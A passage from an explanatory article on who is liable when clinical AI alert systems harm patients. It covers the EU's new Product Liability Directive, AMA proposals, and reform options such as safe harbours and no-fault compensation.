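European patients will soon find it easier to hold the vendor liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member country has to write the rules into its own law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

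A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. One missed case won't prove a defect, since no model catches every patient. The manufacturer's claims will matter, because a model is much easier to call defective if it was sold as catching 80% of cases but catches only 40% under the same conditions.

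The directive also addresses the difficulty of finding out how a model works. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

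A vendor can't use its contract with the hospital to escape liability to the patient, so a licence like HeartWise's would not have the same effect. The vendor can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It generally remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This responsibility could cover a model whose performance has drifted.

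The directive does little for patients harmed because an understaffed ward received too many alerts. If the product is sound but the hospital set a bad alert threshold, the patient must still bring a negligence claim against the hospital. A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the vendor's control, perhaps by retraining it, may become liable as a manufacturer.

### Proposals for reform

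| Proposal | Who pays | What the patient must still prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Each party, according to its part in the harm | Fault and causation | Long disputes over each party's share |
| Vendor indemnity and insurance | The vendor, often by repaying the hospital | The same as now | Depends on the contract and the size of the policy |
| Safe harbour for those who meet set standards | Nobody, if every defendant qualifies | That a defendant fell short of the standards | Can leave an injured patient with nothing |
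| No-fault compensation | A common fund | That care, and not the illness, caused the injury | Less pressure to improve safety |

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, favours a mixture of the first three. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and use is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

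In November it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals and others that require staff to use a particular product to be liable for its harmful errors. That last rule fits Hart's case well, because the hospital's protocol specified what staff should do after the alert. But the proposed protection is for physicians, although nurses receive many of the alerts.

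The shield could also leave an injured patient with nobody to sue successfully if American law protected the physician and product claims stayed as hard to win as they are now. "As intended" would need a careful definition too. Most vendors intend a clinician to examine the patient, so a doctor who treated on the alert alone might not be protected.

Legislators could create a safe harbour to encourage practices that reduce alert fatigue. It could protect a hospital from liability if the hospital had tested the model locally, set a limit on alerts, assigned staff to respond to them and kept its logs. The limit would have to be enforced, or hospitals would have a reason to write good policies and ignore them.

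Berz suggests considering no-fault schemes for cases where nobody can work out which party caused the harm. Families would not have to prove carelessness, but sepsis often kills patients who receive good care, so administrators would still have to decide which deaths were avoidable. Contributions could depend on each hospital's and vendor's record, to preserve some pressure for safety.

For ward alerts, the best starting point is probably to make the hospital compensate the patient first and then let it recover the vendor's share. The hospital chooses the alert threshold and staffing, holds the logs, and can negotiate with the vendor, which a patient or nurse can't. Clinicians would still be liable for their own serious carelessness. Hospitals would object that they can't inspect the models they buy, which is a good reason to strengthen their rights to information and repayment from vendors.
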